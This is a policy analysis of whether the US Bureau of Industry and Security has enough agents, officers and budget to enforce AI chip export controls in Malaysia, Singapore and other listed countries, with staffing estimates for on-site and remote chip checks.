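BIS has few people to visit sites, trace owners and build cases. According to RedState, The Atlantic reported on 24 November 2026 that the bureau employs fewer than 200 special agents, its criminal investigators, with about a dozen stationed abroad. Those agents enforce the rules on everything the EAR cover, from firearms to aircraft parts. Host governments have far more officers near the data centres, but those officers enforce their own countries' laws.

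### The people BIS has now

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the year to September 2025, 54 before shipment and 1,786 after the goods had arrived, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. The five-country licence gives BIS a reason to do most of its AI chip checks before shipment, because it can now visit a Malaysian buyer before any servers leave the factory.

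Export control officers posted at US embassies and consulates did about 88% of the checks, or roughly 1,600. If there were a dozen officers, each averaged about 135 checks in the year, or one every 1.6 working days. At that pace, an officer could not spend a week at a data centre in Johor.

The number of officers abroad is uncertain. A Senate subcommittee counted 11 worldwide in late 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Senate finds Commerce Department’s efforts to enact bans and sanction “inadequate”*. Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, gave a figure of 25 enforcement officials overseas in his House testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget*. He may have counted vacant posts, or staff who are not special agents. Even with 25 officers, they would have averaged about 65 checks each.

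BIS also lost up to 50 skilled staff over 18 months, including specialists in chips and diversion, according to former officials who spoke to CBS News. That is about a tenth of the bureau's staff in 2025. Two of the most senior export control officials left in February 2025, one after more than 30 years at the department. In November 2026, three senior posts were vacant, including the principal deputy for export enforcement.

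The Atlantic also reported that Commerce had moved BIS agents to Secretary Howard Lutnick's personal security detail after some of his regular guards quit. Two former officials said three or four agents typically served at a time. Commerce said the assignments were temporary and that Lutnick faced "the highest level of credible threats in the Department's history", according to The Daily Beast's *Top Trump Goon’s Shocking Secret Bodyguard Move Exposed*. That is about 2% of the total number of agents, so the assignments probably reduced BIS's capacity less than the departures did. Nobody has shown that they delayed a chip case.

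In a more serious allegation, one source told CBS News for *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* that BIS had 50 or 60 investigations involving Nvidia chips and third-party companies, and that most came to almost nothing after meetings with Nvidia executives. Investigators reportedly began passing cases to the FBI. Lutnick's spokesman called claims that he interfered "completely false". If the sources are right, hiring more agents would achieve little until the bureau's leaders let them finish their cases.

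### The 2027 request

The table gives figures from the budget that the White House (2026) sent to Congress in April. Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026. A full-time equivalent is one person working full time for a year.

| | 2025 (actual) | 2026 (estimate) | 2027 (request) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole bureau | $196 million | $235 million | $450 million |
| Export enforcement | $91 million | $122 million | $301 million |
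| Staff travel | $2 million | $4 million | $16 million |
| Staff, in full-time equivalents | 497 | 629 | 1,051 |

The request would pay for 290 more enforcement agents and 40 more export control officers abroad, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026), a trade law firm. It also includes 57 posts for generating leads and prosecuting cases, and 38 for engineers who can decide whether an item needs a licence and testify about it in court.

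BIS would have 1,077 posts in total under its 2027 budget request, 448 more than its 629 staff in 2026. Kessler testified that enforcement would grow from 299 posts to 669, which accounts for 370 of the new posts. The rest are the 38 engineers and 40 posts for tariff investigations. Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027* describes the 1,077 posts as additional, but that can't be right, because the budget document shows only 1,051 full-time equivalents for the whole bureau in 2027. That figure is slightly below 1,077, presumably because some people would start partway through the year.

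Congress has not enacted any of this. BIS now works with 2026 funding that Congress passed in January and President Trump signed on the 23rd, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Final FY2026 NASA/NOAA Appropriations Bill Clears Senate, White House is Next* (2026). A stopgap law keeps agencies at roughly that level until 11 December. According to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), the Senate had passed none of the twelve regular spending bills for 2027 by late November, and the Democrats who will lead its spending committee next year favoured another stopgap lasting into January.

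The main sign of what Congress may agree to is the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' draft, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, which would give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) $414.2 million, 8% less than the request but 76% more than in 2026. Last year's request is a reason for caution. In its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), the bureau asked for 226 posts to add agents at home and more than double the number of officers abroad. The administration wanted enforcement funding to rise by 123%, according to *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, the testimony of BIS's head of enforcement (Peters, 2026). It rose by about 40%, from $87 million to $122 million.

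### Whether more agents would pay for themselves

Lutnick told a House subcommittee in April that new agents would pay for themselves through larger fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Figures from Peters seem to support this claim. In fiscal 2025, the enforcement unit cost $87 million and brought in $192 million in penalties, more than $81 million in forfeitures and $5 million in restitution.

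However, a third of that money came from one case, a $95 million penalty on Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip design software. The largest case of 2026 was also against an established American company, the equipment maker Applied Materials, which agreed to pay $252 million. Such companies have assets and a reputation to protect. A shell company in Kuala Lumpur may have neither, so an agent who spends a year proving that it sold 50 servers may recover nothing.

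The eighteen-fold increase in fines that Commerce advertises has a similar weakness. It compares $324 million in 2025 with $16 million in 2024, which leaves out the $300 million penalty on Seagate in 2023. Congress has good reasons to fund chip investigations, but it should judge them by how much diversion they prevent, because they may well cost more than they raise in fines.

### What the auditors found

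The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Export Controls* (2025) that BIS's funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, while its funded posts rose from 403 to 585. BIS had no long-term workforce plan. It estimated its staffing needs one year at a time for each budget request and had last planned staffing for the whole bureau in 2016, six years before the first AI chip controls.

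Commerce agreed that BIS should write such a plan. In December 2025 it told GAO it did not intend to respond further to the recommendations, and GAO still lists this one as open. Congress is therefore considering a 71% increase in posts without a long-term estimate of the workload.

The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General has criticised how BIS uses its staff. Its May 2026 audit found that BIS had weak methods for picking high-risk shipments to check, in addition to the gaps in records and follow-up described earlier. A second audit in June, *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), concluded that BIS had done too little to enforce the controls on China and Hong Kong.

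On 20 November 2026, the inspector general opened an evaluation of how BIS oversees advanced chips. It could establish how many chip cases BIS had open, who closed them and why. That would help Congress decide whether BIS is mainly short of agents or of decisions.

### How many people the visits would take

Without a published plan, a rough estimate has to start from assumptions. The number of officers needed is:

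sites × visits per site each year × person-days per visit ÷ days each officer can spend on visits

Suppose BIS wants to visit 200 overseas data centres that each hold enough controlled chips to exceed the 12 million TPP limit if they rented them all to Chinese companies. If it visits each site twice a year, each visit takes two officers a working week, including travel and the report, and an officer can spend 150 days a year on visits, the work would take 4,000 person-days a year, or about 27 officers. Nobody has published a count of such sites, and the number could easily be higher than 200, because 334 B200s are enough to exceed the limit and Malaysia alone has approved 117 data centre projects, though many of those may never hold controlled chips.

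That is more officers than BIS has abroad by either count, and it covers only these checks. It would use about two-thirds of the 40 new posts BIS has requested. At an assumed $3,000 per trip, travel would cost $2.4 million, more than half of the bureau's entire travel budget for 2026.

The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High | Officers needed, low to high |
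|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sites to visit | 50 | 200 | 1,000 | 7 to 133 |
| Visits per site each year | 1 | 2 | 4 | 13 to 53 |
| Person-days per visit | 5 | 10 | 20 | 13 to 53 |
| Days each officer spends on visits | 200 | 150 | 100 | 20 to 40 |

Doubling any one of the sites, the visits or the person-days doubles the staffing estimate. The number of sites matters most because it has by far the widest plausible range. It also depends on whether BIS visits every site that could break the limit or only those with known or suspected Chinese customers, which BIS has not explained.

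Ranking sites by risk would cut the work sharply. Monthly visits to the three large Johor sites that Epoch AI has linked to Chinese tenants would take 360 person-days a year, the work of two to three officers. Permanent monitors at all three would take about 15 people, more than the reported number of agents abroad.

The ranking works less well for catching smugglers. A smuggler can use a small buyer that is not on any list of Chinese tenants, so BIS would still need to visit some sites at random. Twenty such visits a year would take about one more officer and a third of another's time.

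Investigations at home could need more people than the visits do. If BIS really had 55 chip cases and put two agents on each full time, the cases would occupy 110 of its fewer than 200 agents. If each agent could handle two cases alone, 28 agents would be enough. Kessler told Congress that his officials had more cases and leads than they could handle, and more than their counterparts at similar agencies had. That supports the request for agents at home, though he had an interest in saying so.

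### What remote checks would save

Remote checks would mostly replace routine counts. If every chip at 150 of the 200 sites could prove its identity and rough location over the internet, BIS could visit those sites only once every two years. It would still visit the other 50 twice a year and make 20 extra visits a year to sites where chips stop responding. Visits would fall from 400 a year to 195, and the number of officers needed from 27 to 13.

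The saving depends on the age of the chips, because Nvidia's identity check does not work on the H100 or H200. If only 100 of the 200 sites had newer chips, BIS would need 270 visits and 18 officers. The saving should grow as operators replace older chips.

Remote checks do not reduce the work of finding out who rents the chips. Analysts still have to read the operators' allocation records, trace the owners of large customers and compare the results with suppliers' reports. If each site takes five days of work per quarter, 200 sites would keep about 20 analysts busy. They could work in Washington, where posts are cheaper and easier to fill than at an embassy.

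| Approach | Officers for visits | Analysts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits twice a year, no remote checks | 27 | 20 | 47 |
| Remote checks at 150 sites | 13 | 20 | 33 |
| Remote checks, and a local official replaces one of the two officers on each visit | 7 | 20 | 27 |

Remote checks halve the number of officers needed but reduce the total by only 30%. BIS may therefore be underestimating its need for analysts. It has asked for 290 agents but only 57 posts for leads and prosecutions combined, and those posts cover every kind of export.

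The last row depends on host governments, which can supply people who speak the language, know local companies and have the legal power to enter a building.

### Malaysia

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export, transship or move through the country any high-performance AI chips of American origin. Under its Strategic Trade Act, companies must notify the authorities at least 30 days before the shipment. Malaysian customs officers can therefore use Malaysian law, rather than the EAR, to stop servers on their way to China.

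Malaysia's export permit covers only chips that leave the country, so it does not apply to a Chinese company that rents servers in Johor. It also depends on exporters declaring their goods honestly, and the gap between Chinese and Malaysian customs figures for servers suggests that many may already have been describing them falsely. Exporters who mislabel servers will not apply for a permit, but the requirement gives Malaysian prosecutors a simple offence to charge if officers inspect the shipment.

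Malaysia's planned disclosure of chip imports and power use would be more useful for finding suspects. An operator that had imported 917 H100 servers would need about 9 megawatts to run them all. If it reported using 2 megawatts a year later, officials could ask where the rest of the servers were. The comparison would work best if Malaysia shared both figures with BIS and collected them for each building, since a national total would hide one operator's gap.

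Malaysia has also opened an investigation into whether a Megaspeed subsidiary exported AI hardware it had imported, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*, which cites Reuters. Megaspeed announced that it would audit its inventory to account for all its restricted GPUs. The audit is weak evidence because the company under investigation commissioned it, but Malaysian officers could use it as a list of serial numbers to check.

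### Singapore and the 917 servers

Singapore has relied on prosecution. In February 2025 it charged three men with fraud, alleging that they misled server suppliers about who would use the equipment. In November 2026 it charged an executive, a Chinese national, over the purchase of 917 servers, according to Tom's Hardware. That charge is still unproven. The Tom's Hardware headline calls the servers smuggled, but the article describes the purchases as questionable and says only that the servers may contain Nvidia chips.

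If the 917 were eight-chip servers at the $270,000 each assumed for the Johor site, they would hold 7,336 chips and be worth about $248 million. That is roughly a tenth of the value of the servers Company-1 bought in the Supermicro case, and about 18 times the $13.4 million of shipments C4ADS traced through public records.

Singapore's government has said that it has no legal duty to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but that it will not tolerate companies that use deception in Singapore to evade them. A fraud charge fits that position because lying to a supplier about the end user is an offence in Singapore regardless of American law. Prosecutors do not have to prove a breach of the EAR, but they do have to prove that the supplier was deceived. That takes evidence from the supplier, so Singapore's public complaint about Supermicro's limited cooperation matters.

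Fraud law does not apply, however, if a Chinese company rents servers in Singapore under its own name and nobody lies. The remote-access rule would still require a licence above 12 million TPP, and BIS would be responsible for enforcing it.

### Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil

Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil have taken fewer visible steps. Thailand appears in the American cases mainly as a source of company names. In one example, the defendants allegedly ordered 1,250 servers from a Californian seller in the names of two Thai firms. Thai officials could help by checking whether a buyer has real premises and customers, which one official could do in a day.

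Indonesia's best-known case is INF Tech's rental in Jakarta, which appears to have been lawful. The country has long lacked a comprehensive law on exporting civilian goods with military uses, so its officials would have less law to enforce than Malaysian officials if someone tried to ship the racks to China. Cooperation from Indosat, the operator, would matter more than cooperation from the government.

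Brazil controls exports of goods that could help make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles, in line with the international agreements it has joined. Those agreements do not cover AI chips as such. Since there is no public smuggling case to investigate, Brazil could reasonably ask BIS to explain why it is on the list before spending money on enforcement.

### Pressure or cooperation

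BIS's threats to punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions, should work best on Malaysia, which depends heavily on data centre investment. The prospect of losing chips probably helped persuade its government to tell operators to follow the American rule.

Carrying out the threats would be harder to justify. Import restrictions would hurt exporters that have nothing to do with data centres. They could also end the cooperation BIS needs most, since its officers cannot enter a building in Malaysia without the government's consent. Even if the government still consented to visits, losing local help would raise the number of officers needed from 7 to 13, assuming remote checks at 150 sites.

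Host governments can also reasonably argue that they need not enforce American law. Their parliaments did not pass the 12 million limit, and renting computing power to a Chinese company is ordinary business under their laws. China is the largest trading partner of all five countries, so a government that polices the limit for Washington risks harming relations with Beijing. The argument is much weaker when someone has forged an end-user certificate or lied to customs, because that breaks the host country's law too.

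Trade agreements offer a middle way. BIS reports that several countries have signed agreements with the United States that require them to align with American export controls and coordinate on enforcement. It has also negotiated deals with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia that offer access to advanced chips in return for security commitments. A government that has signed such an agreement can tell its public that it received something in exchange. But it could withdraw if it decided the deal was bad, and a promise to align with the controls does not provide inspectors.

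BIS would get more help from host governments if it asked them to enforce only their own laws. They would investigate false declarations, fraud and unlicensed exports, using serial numbers and shipping records from BIS. American officials would enforce the rental limit through suppliers and licences rather than ask a Malaysian court to do so. BIS would keep the heavier penalties for governments that block visits, and would not punish a country simply because smugglers had used it.

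The treatment of Singapore does little to encourage other countries to cooperate. Its officers joined BIS agents on the Megaspeed visit in June 2025 and its prosecutors had brought charges, but it still went on the five-country list alongside countries that had done less. There was a case for listing it because so much hardware passes through companies registered there. Still, BIS should publish what a country has to do to leave the list, such as admitting inspectors within two days and sharing import records each month. Otherwise the other four governments have little reason to expect that cooperating will give their data centres easier access to chips.
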